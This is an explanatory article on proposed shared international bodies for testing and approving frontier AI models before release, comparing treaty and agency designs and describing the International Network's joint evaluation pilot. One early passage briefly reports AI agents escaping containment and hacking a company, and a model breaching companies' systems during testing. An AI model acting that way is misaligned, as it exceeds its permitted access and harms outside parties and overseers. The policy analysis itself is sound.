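# Shared multinational approval bodies for frontier AI models, and what happens when a member leaves

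## What is a shared approval body for AI models, and does one exist?

A shared approval body for AI models is a proposed international institution that would test the most capable models before their developers release them and decide, for several countries at once, whether the release may go ahead. No such body exists as of December 2026, although governments, researchers and AI companies have proposed parts of one. Countries already share regulators for medicines, aircraft and insurance, and members have left some of them. A body for AI would face the same risk. The damage from an exit would depend on which member left and how much the members had agreed to share.

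### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 governments and the European Union used a looser definition, which Computer Weekly reported as any highly capable general-purpose model that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The narrower definition suits a regulator better, but its threshold keeps changing, so a model that needed approval one year may be unremarkable two years later.

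Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model, before release, for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Evaluators might check whether the model can guide a novice towards making a pathogen or find exploitable software flaws without help, and then look for ways around its refusals. Suppose they find that a hypothetical model gives usable help with a cyberattack in 4 out of 100 attempts. Someone with legal authority must then decide whether 4 is too many. That separate decision, with or without conditions, is the approval. An institute can evaluate models for years without approving or refusing any of them.

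A body with authority only over release would also have had nothing to decide in two incidents recounted in CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*, because neither began with a customer using a newly released product. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped containment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had breached three companies' systems during testing.

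### Five degrees of sharing

Suppose a company in Canada has finished a frontier model and wants to sell it in Canada, Norway and Singapore. Suppose also that each country forbids release without approval and has its own testing institute. If the countries don't cooperate, the company files three applications, goes through three rounds of tests and waits for three decisions.

At a minimum, the three governments can agree on *common test methods*. Their institutes choose the same tasks and scoring to measure, for example, a model's skill at breaking into computer networks. Each institute still runs its own tests and each government still makes its own decision, but scores from Oslo and Ottawa are comparable. Britain and Norway have not gone this far. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, ministers who met on 12 November 2026 undertook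 to explore sharing best practice on testing and evaluation between the UK's AI Security Institute and AI Norway.

With *joint testing*, the institutes test the model as one team and write one set of findings. The three governments may still draw different conclusions from those findings. For example, Singapore might approve the model, Canada might approve it with conditions, and Norway might refuse. Government institutes already run joint testing exercises through an international network, which grew out of an agreement that the UK government announced at the Seoul AI summit in 2024.

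Under *reliance*, not everyone has to take part in the testing. Canada's institute evaluates the model. The Norwegian regulator reads the Canadian findings, perhaps orders a few extra tests with prompts in Norwegian, and decides for itself. Norway avoids most of the work and remains entirely free to refuse approval. But it loses a first-hand view of the model, so it may not notice a mistake in Canada's evaluation.

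Under *mutual recognition*, national regulators must honour each other's approvals, so each country also loses much of its freedom to refuse a model. Canada's approval counts in Norway as if Norway had issued it, and vice versa. There is still no common institution. Developers have an incentive to apply wherever the examiners are most lenient, so the arrangement lasts only as long as each government trusts the weakest regulator in the group.

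A shared approval body in the strict sense makes *one joint decision*. The company files a single application with an institution that all three countries belong to. One national team, the lead evaluator, runs the assessment for all three. The members then decide under an agreed voting rule, and the result applies in every member country. If Norway votes against approval and loses, the model still goes on sale there.

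The disruption a member's exit can cause depends largely on how far the members have gone along this scale. A country that leaves an agreement on test methods keeps every approval it has issued, because it issued them all itself. But if Norway leaves a joint body after the model has gone on sale, Norwegian banks and hospitals may be running a model whose only approval came from that body, and which possibly no Norwegian authority has ever assessed.

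### Home, market and host states

A home state is the country whose law governs the developer and can stop it from sharing a model. In the example, that is Canada. Norway is a market state, a country where people buy or use the model. If the joint body has its seat in Singapore, Singapore is the host state. These roles overlap, since Canada is also a market state for its own company's model, and a single country could hold all three roles.

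If Canada left, the body could lose access to new models, because Canadian law could stop the company from handing over its next one. If Norway left, testing would continue unchanged, but the body's decisions would apply in a smaller territory. Developers submit to testing to reach customers, so losing one small market would hardly matter to them, but losing several large ones would. If Singapore left, the first problems would involve the building, the secure computers and the staff, whose residence permits and legal protections depend on the host government.

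### Why governments would share the decision, and why they might refuse

The most practical reason to share an approval body is expertise. Testing a frontier model takes secure facilities and specialists in fields such as biosecurity and hacking, which a small state would struggle to assemble alone. The leaders who signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asked that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation, which suggests that most countries don't already have them.

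A shared body also avoids repeated work. If twenty countries each ran their own approval procedure, the same model would go through much the same tests twenty times, and evaluators would learn very little from the twentieth round. They might learn a good deal from the second, though, because a fresh team can catch what the first one missed. Some duplication is therefore worthwhile, since a mistake by a shared body that tests only once would affect every member.

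Another argument for a shared body is that harm can cross borders. CNA reported that Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, gave this reason for backing the Call. If Norway refuses a model and Canada allows it, an attacker in Canada can still use it against a Norwegian hospital. Unlike joint testing, a joint decision addresses this problem, but only among the members, so the argument is much stronger for a body that includes the main home states.

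Those home states have the most to lose by sharing. A thorough evaluation gives outsiders a close look at an unreleased model, and tests for help with weapons may draw on classified knowledge. Every additional national team adds people who could leak either one. Reliance partly solves this problem, since the home state can do the sensitive testing itself and share only its findings. But the other countries must then trust a government that may want its own company to succeed.

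Sovereignty is a broader objection. After a leaders' meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron convened in November 2026, Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for more technical exchange on risk assessment but added that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Her position is compatible with common methods, joint testing and reliance, but hard to reconcile with a vote that Japan could lose.

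Industrial interest has the same effect. Governments increasingly treat leadership in AI as a matter of national competitiveness, according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. Global News reported that Canada's government announced a $1.6 billion investment in the Canadian developer Cohere, and that Prime Minister Mark Carney told reporters, "We are not waiting for the future of AI to be decided somewhere else." On a shared body, a government that had invested in one developer would vote on that developer's models and on its rivals'.

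Competition can also be a reason to decide together. More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, covered by Business Standard, that urges the US government to support international tools for pacing automated AI development. They reasoned that a company that slows down alone lets its competitors move ahead. The same is true of a country that delays a model alone, and a joint decision would at least keep members from undercutting one another.

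### Where things stand in December 2026

Three international initiatives from 2026 come closest to a shared approval body, but none creates a power to approve or refuse a model. The European Commission has some powers over AI models in the EU, but it does not license them before release.

Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched the Call for Control on 21 September. Its signatories want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

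The Call uses the word "mandatory" in its request to companies, but it leaves open who would impose the tests and what would happen to a model that failed them. The proposed institution could convene governments, but they would still have to decide what to do. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) likewise reports that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

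Støre compared the future institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, as News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported. Stubb also prefers an agency of that kind, within the UN, but has left the form open to avoid losing governments with reservations about the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). The atomic agency publishes safety standards and inspects nuclear material, but national regulators license reactors. An AI body with the same powers would therefore verify and report, but would not take over the approval of AI models.

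Press counts of the signatories differ. InfoCom reported 22 countries, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21. The list that the President of the Republic of Finland published at the launch has 22 names from 20 countries, because two of the leaders are Finnish and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. More importantly, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed as of 22 September, according to Stanciuc. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based in the United States, so a body made up of the launch signatories would consist largely of market states asking to examine models that another government could withhold.

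The initiative has moved slowly since then. Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reports that leaders from 31 countries took part in an online follow-up meeting, and that experts from interested states are now due to discuss possible international mechanisms. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, opposes this approach. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argued that a world agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the US could hold developers to account today under existing European legislation and laws against computer attacks. He is probably right about the timing, but prosecuting a company for an attack happens after the damage and doesn't settle who should decide beforehand whether to approve a model.

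The Paris Declaration followed on 9 November, and this time companies signed alongside governments. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* listed six countries and ten companies, but the text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Only five of those governments were also on the Call's launch list. BetaKit noted that the American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google and Meta.

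The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards. They agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to build a public repository for them. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, which approval at release would not cover. They make a weaker commitment to outside evaluation, which they will support "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. Governments and companies also agree to share timely information about serious incidents.

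On the scale of sharing, this amounts to common methods and published findings that another regulator could one day rely on. The declaration leaves authority with individual states, since developers are to follow safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight. The word "recognized" allows a national regulator to adopt a standard that someone else wrote, but nothing obliges it to accept another regulator's decision.

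The declaration is not binding, and the French presidency's communiqué set out no timetable or sanctions, Libnanews reported. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The next chance for a firmer commitment may be Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global agreement on AI.

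China has taken a different route by founding the World AI Cooperation Organisation, based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan, signed the agreement to establish it on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that is meant to promote international cooperation and global governance and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

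Published accounts give little detail about the organisation's powers. Those from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, and the Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) cover its purposes and principles, but neither mentions a power to test, approve or refuse a model. The organisation does have a founding agreement, members and a host state, which the Call and the Paris Declaration do not, and it is the only one of the three initiatives with a membership that a government could formally give up. Kazakhstan is involved in both the organisation and the Call, which its president signed.

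## What designs have been proposed?

Researchers and the heads of AI companies have described possible shared bodies in more detail than any government has. Their designs can be compared by who the members are, what the body judges, who decides, what sanction follows and who pays. They differ most in what the body would judge, which may be a model, a developer, a country's regulator or a training run before the model exists. Most leave the decision on release to national authorities, so they are not shared approval bodies in the strict sense, which requires members to decide jointly.

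### Designs that start with several countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify its member states. The organisation would develop minimum standards with national regulators, then check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. If Canada joined, auditors would examine Canada's regulator, which would still decide by itself whether a Canadian developer could release a model.

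Members would penalise an uncertified country by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include its AI, and they could also stop selling it specialised chips. The idea comes partly from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines but leaves enforcement to governments. If the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that a country's oversight falls below ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. The AI organisation could likewise work without special treaty powers, because each member would impose the bans under its own law.

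Governments often hesitate to punish one another, so Trager and colleagues also suggest a stricter version, in which a country would have to write the trade bans into its own law to earn a certificate. Enforcement would then happen by default. This version is more vulnerable to members leaving, because the departure of a few large markets could reduce it to the looser version or end it.

The proposal leaves open whether the organisation should be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a public-private partnership. Its board would include countries with and without frontier developers, technical experts and civil society groups. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reserves seats for the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology at the time, and an AI board could do the same for the countries most advanced in AI. Weighted votes or decisions by consensus would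 also give powerful states more influence, which may be needed to get them to join. The governance plan includes no rule on funding.

Leaving companies to their national regulators preserves sovereignty and allows a quick response to violations, according to Trager and colleagues. It also helps to protect secrets, because anyone who inspects a leading developer closely enough to judge its safety may learn how it trains its models. Some governments might join an inspecting body to gain that knowledge. National regulators would therefore deal with their own companies and pass on only what the organisation needs to know. A country without the means to supervise its developers could ask the organisation to monitor them, but the country would still have to impose any penalties itself.

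*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would look at companies and data centres more directly. It resembles the institution that Stubb and Støre have in mind. The agency would set standards, monitor compliance and, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), help its members benefit from the technology. National regulators could still authorise or refuse each release. Monitoring would start with the documents that companies publish and move on to remote checks of computer chips. On-site inspections might come much later, as they did for the IAEA, whose model inspection agreement came thirteen years after its founding.

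Under a second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that didn't comply with the agency's standards. Stockpiling chips would offer little protection, because new generations make old ones uncompetitive within months or years. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of US allies, without China. He doesn't specify a voting rule or budget for it.

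Critics of the nuclear analogy have argued that governments don't agree on how dangerous frontier AI is, that software, unlike uranium, is intangible, and that the atomic agency has failed. Belfield replies that evaluations will produce evidence about the danger, that training needs huge and visible data centres, and that the agency has had considerable success by most assessments. His point about data centres is persuasive for training but not for release, because a thief can copy a finished model without building a data centre. An agency that counts chips would therefore be better at finding a large training run than at controlling what happens to the trained model. Belfield also accepts that his case weakens if developers learn to train frontier models with less computing power or across many sites.

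The most restrictive design would apply before a model is trained. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans. The treaty would regulate training runs by their size, measured in arithmetic operations. Developers could train freely below 10²² operations and would need approval between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training above 10²⁴ would be illegal, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

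Suppose a Canadian company plans a run of 5 × 10²³ operations. Canada would have to report it in advance and give the treaty's technical body access to the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the data centre would then each have to approve the run in writing, so either could stop it. The company couldn't go ahead with a run ten times larger, at 5 × 10²⁴ operations, even if both inspectors were in favour.

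An Executive Council, starting with the United States and China, would direct the technical body and could admit other countries later. The council would decide by consensus, and each council member could veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries could join the coalition and might be invited to debates, but they could not vote. The council members would pay the regular budget. The technical body could pause a run that showed worrying capabilities. If a government broke the rules, members would first use diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, and could then disrupt its AI project.

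This treaty would leave a release regulator with very little to do. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the proposed limit. In their earlier proposal, Trager and colleagues gave the same limit of 10²⁴ as an example of the size above which a developer would need a licence, whereas this treaty would ban models above it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will for such a treaty today and suggest reaching it in stages.

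Licensing could also be introduced through a two-layer treaty, as in a proposal published through the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Countries would first join a framework convention that sets general aims and creates a forum for further negotiation. A separate protocol would then introduce licensing and bind only the countries that joined it. Governments used this approach to protect the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set out general duties, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 added limits on particular chemicals.

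A licensing system has a built-in sanction, since a developer without a licence can't lawfully go ahead. The protocol would have to settle whether national regulators or a common body issued the licences. It would also need rules on voting and funding, although parties to framework conventions usually pay contributions according to an agreed scale. Separating the convention from the protocol makes it easier for hesitant governments to join. But a developer's home state could sign the convention and stay out of the protocol, and the licensing rules would then not apply to its developers.

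### Designs that start inside one country

In the summer of 2026, the heads of three leading AI companies each asked the United States to take the lead. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that all three wanted outside scrutiny of frontier models before release, but disagreed about whether the government alone should make the final decision.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would give the government the most power. On 10 June he called for mandatory outside audits and for government power to stop dangerous models, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026) reported. He wants an agency like the FAA. Qualified third parties would test models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems and automated research that could accelerate the other dangers, according to The Decoder's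 *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The agency could then block a release or pull a model already available. Axios reported that it would have the power to block releases from its first day. As a federal agency, it would normally run on public money.

OpenAI published a weaker plan eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block deployment. Amodei's proposal includes both evaluation and approval.

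In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis called for a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is funded by industry and oversees US brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The AI body's board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, and industry would probably provide most of its money. The SEC would also oversee the AI body, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026).

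The standards body would use scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release, and a bad result would initially have no legal consequence. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The rule could cover models from any country, including those that anyone can download, but models below the frontier would be exempt. Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

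*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the three companies were planning a related body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by early 2027. The account comes from The Information, which relied on unnamed sources, and Stan's outlet had not verified it. The authority would reportedly set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, though its enforcement powers remained undefined. The companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled because a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

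Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went furthest towards an international design. Axios reports that he called for a US-led forum to certify both countries and companies. Those that refused to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. Trager and colleagues proposed a similar sanction, but without the main home country of frontier developers leading the body.

Hassabis hopes that his framework will lead to shared international standards, but a US standards body wouldn't become multinational just because other countries used its results. If Norway, for example, passed a law allowing the sale of any model that had passed the American review, it would be recognising American decisions without a vote on them. To make the standards body a shared one, the United States would have to give other governments seats, votes and access to the test findings, and replace supervision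 by a US agency with joint supervision by the members. The South African news site TechCentral objects that Hassabis's framework gives African governments no say over which models reach their markets.

Even with those changes, a model could pass review and still be unavailable abroad. TechCentral notes that the framework would leave Washington's export-control powers in place. The US government used those powers in June 2026 against two Anthropic models already on the market. Other members of a multinational version would therefore need the home state to promise not to override a joint approval, or at least to agree to a rule on when it could.

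The Standards Authority could spread across borders more easily, because its member companies could apply the same tests everywhere without waiting for a treaty. But it couldn't forbid a release by a company that hadn't agreed to obey it. A government could give the authority's standards legal force by making compliance a condition of sale, and the Paris Declaration allows for this. If several governments did so, they would need a way to supervise the authority together, or private companies would effectively be writing the law for all of them.

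Amodei's agency would need counterparts with similar powers in other countries. Those agencies could recognize each other's decisions or hand the decisions to a joint board. Anthropic wrote its framework mainly for the US government but intends policymakers elsewhere to adapt it. According to a summary by Fudan University in Shanghai, Amodei has also proposed a coalition of the United States and its allies to coordinate the governance of AI risks, share parts of the AI supply chain and tighten controls on chip exports. The coalition's members could form a shared body, but coordination alone would not oblige them to accept votes they lost.

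### Objections and replies

A system that certifies countries can miss weak regulators. A government might pass all the required laws and then let its regulator approve every model without a serious test, which an audit of its legislation would not reveal. Trager and colleagues would therefore audit results as well. They cite the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, which assesses countries on 11 outcomes in addition to their laws. Individual members could also run their own checks, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does alongside the International Civil Aviation Organization.

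Evidence from other fields gives this reply some support. The share of countries that complied with the task force's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Neither trend shows that certification caused the improvement, since aircraft also became much safer over those years and compliance with recommendations doesn't prove effective enforcement. Mistakes are also easier to notice in aviation because crashes are public, while a dangerous capability that a regulator missed may stay hidden until someone misuses it.

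The arrangement that protects developers' secrets makes the problem worse, because international auditors would have the least access to the leading developers, whose home regulators would handle all the sensitive material. Extra checks by other members would help only if the home state let their experts in. Trager and colleagues also concede that foreign monitoring of companies would be controversial and could make the organisation's certificate less desirable. Outcome audits would probably catch a regulator that does no work, but they would have trouble exposing a competent one that favours its own country's companies.

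A body without the United States or China would miss most frontier developers. Trager and colleagues propose starting with a small group of countries if necessary and using access to their markets to attract others. This could influence developers that need customers in those countries, but only if the group included several large markets. Restricting market access also wouldn't help much with models that anyone can download. TechCentral notes that no authority can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, the numerical settings that make it work. The founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu released his latest model this way and argues that broad access makes AI safer.

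Belfield's agency would get its leverage from chips, whose main producers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would have substantial leverage without China, but almost none without the United States. Hassabis's proposed body would rely on access to the American market instead. TechCentral points out that he doesn't explain how a body based in the United States would compel Chinese companies to submit their models. It could keep an untested Chinese model off the American market, but it couldn't stop people elsewhere from using it.

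Scher and colleagues take the objection most seriously and put both the United States and China on the council. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but others did not, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. These are rough guesses about a halt to development, not a delay to one release, but they suggest that adding China would gain more time than perfecting an American regulator. However, either country could then block any council decision, including one about its own developers.

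If democracies form a coalition, the countries they leave out may build a rival. Trager and colleagues partly accept this criticism. A club of friendly countries could start sooner and share secrets more easily, but it would have less legitimacy elsewhere, and outsiders would be less likely to follow its standards. They reply that a club and a global body can coexist, with basic standards for everyone and stricter ones for the club. A club might even encourage a wider agreement, because governments would know that the others could proceed without them.

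Belfield adds that American export controls already deny China the most advanced chips, so an agreement that offered a way to regain access would be less hostile than the present situation. The comparison is fair only if China could realistically meet the conditions. Its government might not believe that a group of US allies would judge its compliance fairly.

The claim that a democratic coalition would cause the split is also weaker now, because China founded the World AI Cooperation Organisation before any democratic approval body existed. That organisation would still exist without a democratic coalition. The greater danger is that both groups acquire approval powers and refuse to recognise each other's decisions. Developers could then choose the more lenient group, and a country that left one could join the other.

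Industry funding creates a risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. TechCentral quotes Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, as warning that a process limited to companies "solves the companies' problems" while governments merely appear to act.

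Hassabis argues that the body needs substantial funding to hire first-rate specialists and pay for large-scale testing. His safeguards are federal oversight, an exemption for models below the frontier and a board that, according to TechCentral, would have a majority of independent experts. He also wants the body to develop its own secret tests, because at first it would consult the developers when writing its evaluations. The reported Standards Authority would lack federal oversight, so the objection applies to it much more strongly.

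The small number of payers is another weakness. A whole industry of brokers funds FINRA, whereas Belfield expects the governance of frontier AI to focus on 5 to 10 companies. If five companies shared the budget equally, each would supply 20% and could threaten to withhold that money after an unwelcome decision. A compulsory fee set by law would remove most of this leverage. Public funding would only partly solve the problem, because a government that pays for the body may also have invested in a developer. In Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the council members that supply the money also hold the vetoes.

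### The designs compared

In this table, "open" means that the proposal or the reporting on it has not settled the point.

| Design | Members | What it judges | Who decides | Sanction | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization (2023) | States | A country's laws and regulator | A mixed board; voting rule open | Import bans by other members, possibly also chip export bans | Open |
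| International AI Agency with a Secure Chips Agreement (2024) | Probably the US and its allies | Companies and data centres | The agency on compliance, national regulators on release; voting rule open | No advanced chips for non-compliant countries | Open |
| Coalition under the draft superintelligence treaty (2025) | Any state, with the US and China as first council members | Training runs | US and Chinese inspectors on each run; the council by consensus, with vetoes | Refusal or pause of training; economic sanctions and stronger measures against states | Council members |
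| Licensing protocol under a framework convention | States that join the protocol | Developers or models | National regulators or a common body, as the parties agree | No licence | Usually the parties |
| FAA-style agency (2026) | The US at first | Models | A federal agency, after third-party tests | Blocked release or withdrawal of the model | Presumably the public |
| FINRA-style standards body (2026) | The US at first | Models | The body, under federal oversight | None at first; later exclusion from the US market | Mostly developers |
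| US-led international forum (2026) | States, under US leadership | Countries and companies | The forum; voting rule open | Loss of access to frontier models and markets | Open |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (reported in 2026) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Outside auditors, and models through its testing standards | The authority, without government oversight | Open | Presumably the companies |

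## How do countries test frontier models together now?

Most of these designs depend on national institutes that can test a model and trust one another's results. Nine countries and the European Union have begun that work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network doesn't supply models, so each institute has to get them from developers. In September 2026, reports emerged that the White House had asked two American companies to withhold new models from Britain.

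### The International Network

The Network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. China is not a member. Unlike the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration, the Network includes the United States, so the main home country of frontier developers can compare tests with countries that mostly buy models rather than develop them.

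The Network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It later dropped "safety" from its name and shifted its focus to the science of evaluation. Its stated aim is now to develop internationally recognised ways of measuring what advanced AI can do, which is narrower because it doesn't include deciding how much capability is too much.

The AI Security Institute does not mention any power to demand a model from a developer, to approve or refuse a model, or to make one member accept another's results. On the scale of sharing, this arrangement amounts to common test methods and joint testing.

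At a 2025 meeting in San Diego, the members agreed on several principles that would help one regulator use another's findings. Evaluators should decide the purpose of a test before they design it, state how uncertain the results are, and document their methods well enough for others to repeat them. They should also match the test to its purpose, which may be to find the best performance anyone could get from a model or the performance ordinary users would see. A regulator worried about skilled attackers needs to know the best possible performance, while a hospital choosing software cares more about ordinary use.

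The meeting did not settle how closely evaluation reports should follow a fixed template, or how much evaluators should disclose about methods that could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. Both questions would matter to a shared approval body, because a country that relies on the lead evaluator's report needs enough detail to check it, and the most useful details may also be the most dangerous to circulate. The members also lack settled methods for testing whole AI systems, in which a model works with other software and tools.

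Britain coordinates the Network in 2026 and has promised more detailed guidance. In April, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said that Britain would publish best practice on evaluation at the institutes' July meeting, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She also said that many countries wanted to learn from the British institute's work, which that month included a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. When Britain can't test a model, any of those countries without access of their own also lose what they could have learned from the test.

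### Three institutes and one model

The Network's first joint exercise showed that competent teams can easily get different scores from the same model. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) describes the three public benchmarks they used. GSM8K consists of school maths word problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. MMMLU tests the model in fourteen languages.

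The teams met weekly, recorded their settings and used two different software platforms. They wanted to learn about joint testing rather than about Llama, and acknowledged that some of the benchmarks were probably already too easy to reveal much about a strong model.

| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | Method on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before debugging) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
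| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

Singapore's first score on the maths problems was 6.5 percentage points below the American score. All three teams had shown the model eight examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams had even used the same examples. The institutes exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together to find the cause of the gap.

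The teams traced the gap to their limits on the length of the model's answers and to the software that extracts the final answer from the text. A tight limit can cut the model off before it reaches its answer, and the software can miss a correct number in an unexpected format. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. A regulator who had read only Singapore's original report could not have spotted the error.

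The gap on reading comprehension was larger, and nobody had made a mistake. The American team had spent extra time refining its instructions to the model, and its score was 9.4 points above the British one. The scoring method helps to explain why instructions matter so much. An F1 score combines precision (P), the share of words in the model's answer that belong to the correct answer, with recall (R), the share of the correct answer's words that the model gives:

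F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the correct answer is "Oslo" and the model outputs "in Oslo, Norway". Recall is 1, precision is 1/3, and the F1 score is 0.5. If the evaluator tells the model to answer in as few words as possible, it may output "Oslo" and score 1, although both outputs name the right city.

A gap like this could change an approval body's decision. Suppose the body refused any model that scored above 80 on a similar test of a dangerous skill. With these scores, it would refuse the model if the American institute led the evaluation, but not if the British or Singaporean institute did. The rule would therefore have to specify both the threshold and how much effort evaluators must put into their prompts. For dangerous skills, the highest score is usually the best guide, because a determined attacker will also work on the prompts.

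The institutes tried reporting a range of scores across different prompting strategies, which gave a fuller picture of the model. They also discussed registering the design of each experiment in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results. These steps would make it harder for a national team to choose settings that favor its own country's developer.

Only the American institute ran the language benchmark. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages with less training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the American team gave the model its examples of step-by-step reasoning in English, so the test itself may have contributed to the difference. Members suggested afterwards working with native speakers. A market state with no frontier developer can improve an evaluation here, since a model's safeguards may also work differently across languages.

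The pilot avoided the hardest practical problem, which is getting access to an unreleased model. The developer of such a model decides who gets access, for how long and to which version. Llama was public, so each institute could run it without asking Meta for permission, and the teams could exchange their logs freely.

### How institutes get models before release

In June 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would give Britain "early or priority access" to models for safety research, as Tech Monitor's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* reported. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up that year, now receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements with the main developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A developer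 doesn't need AISI's approval, so it can decline to share a model and release it anyway.

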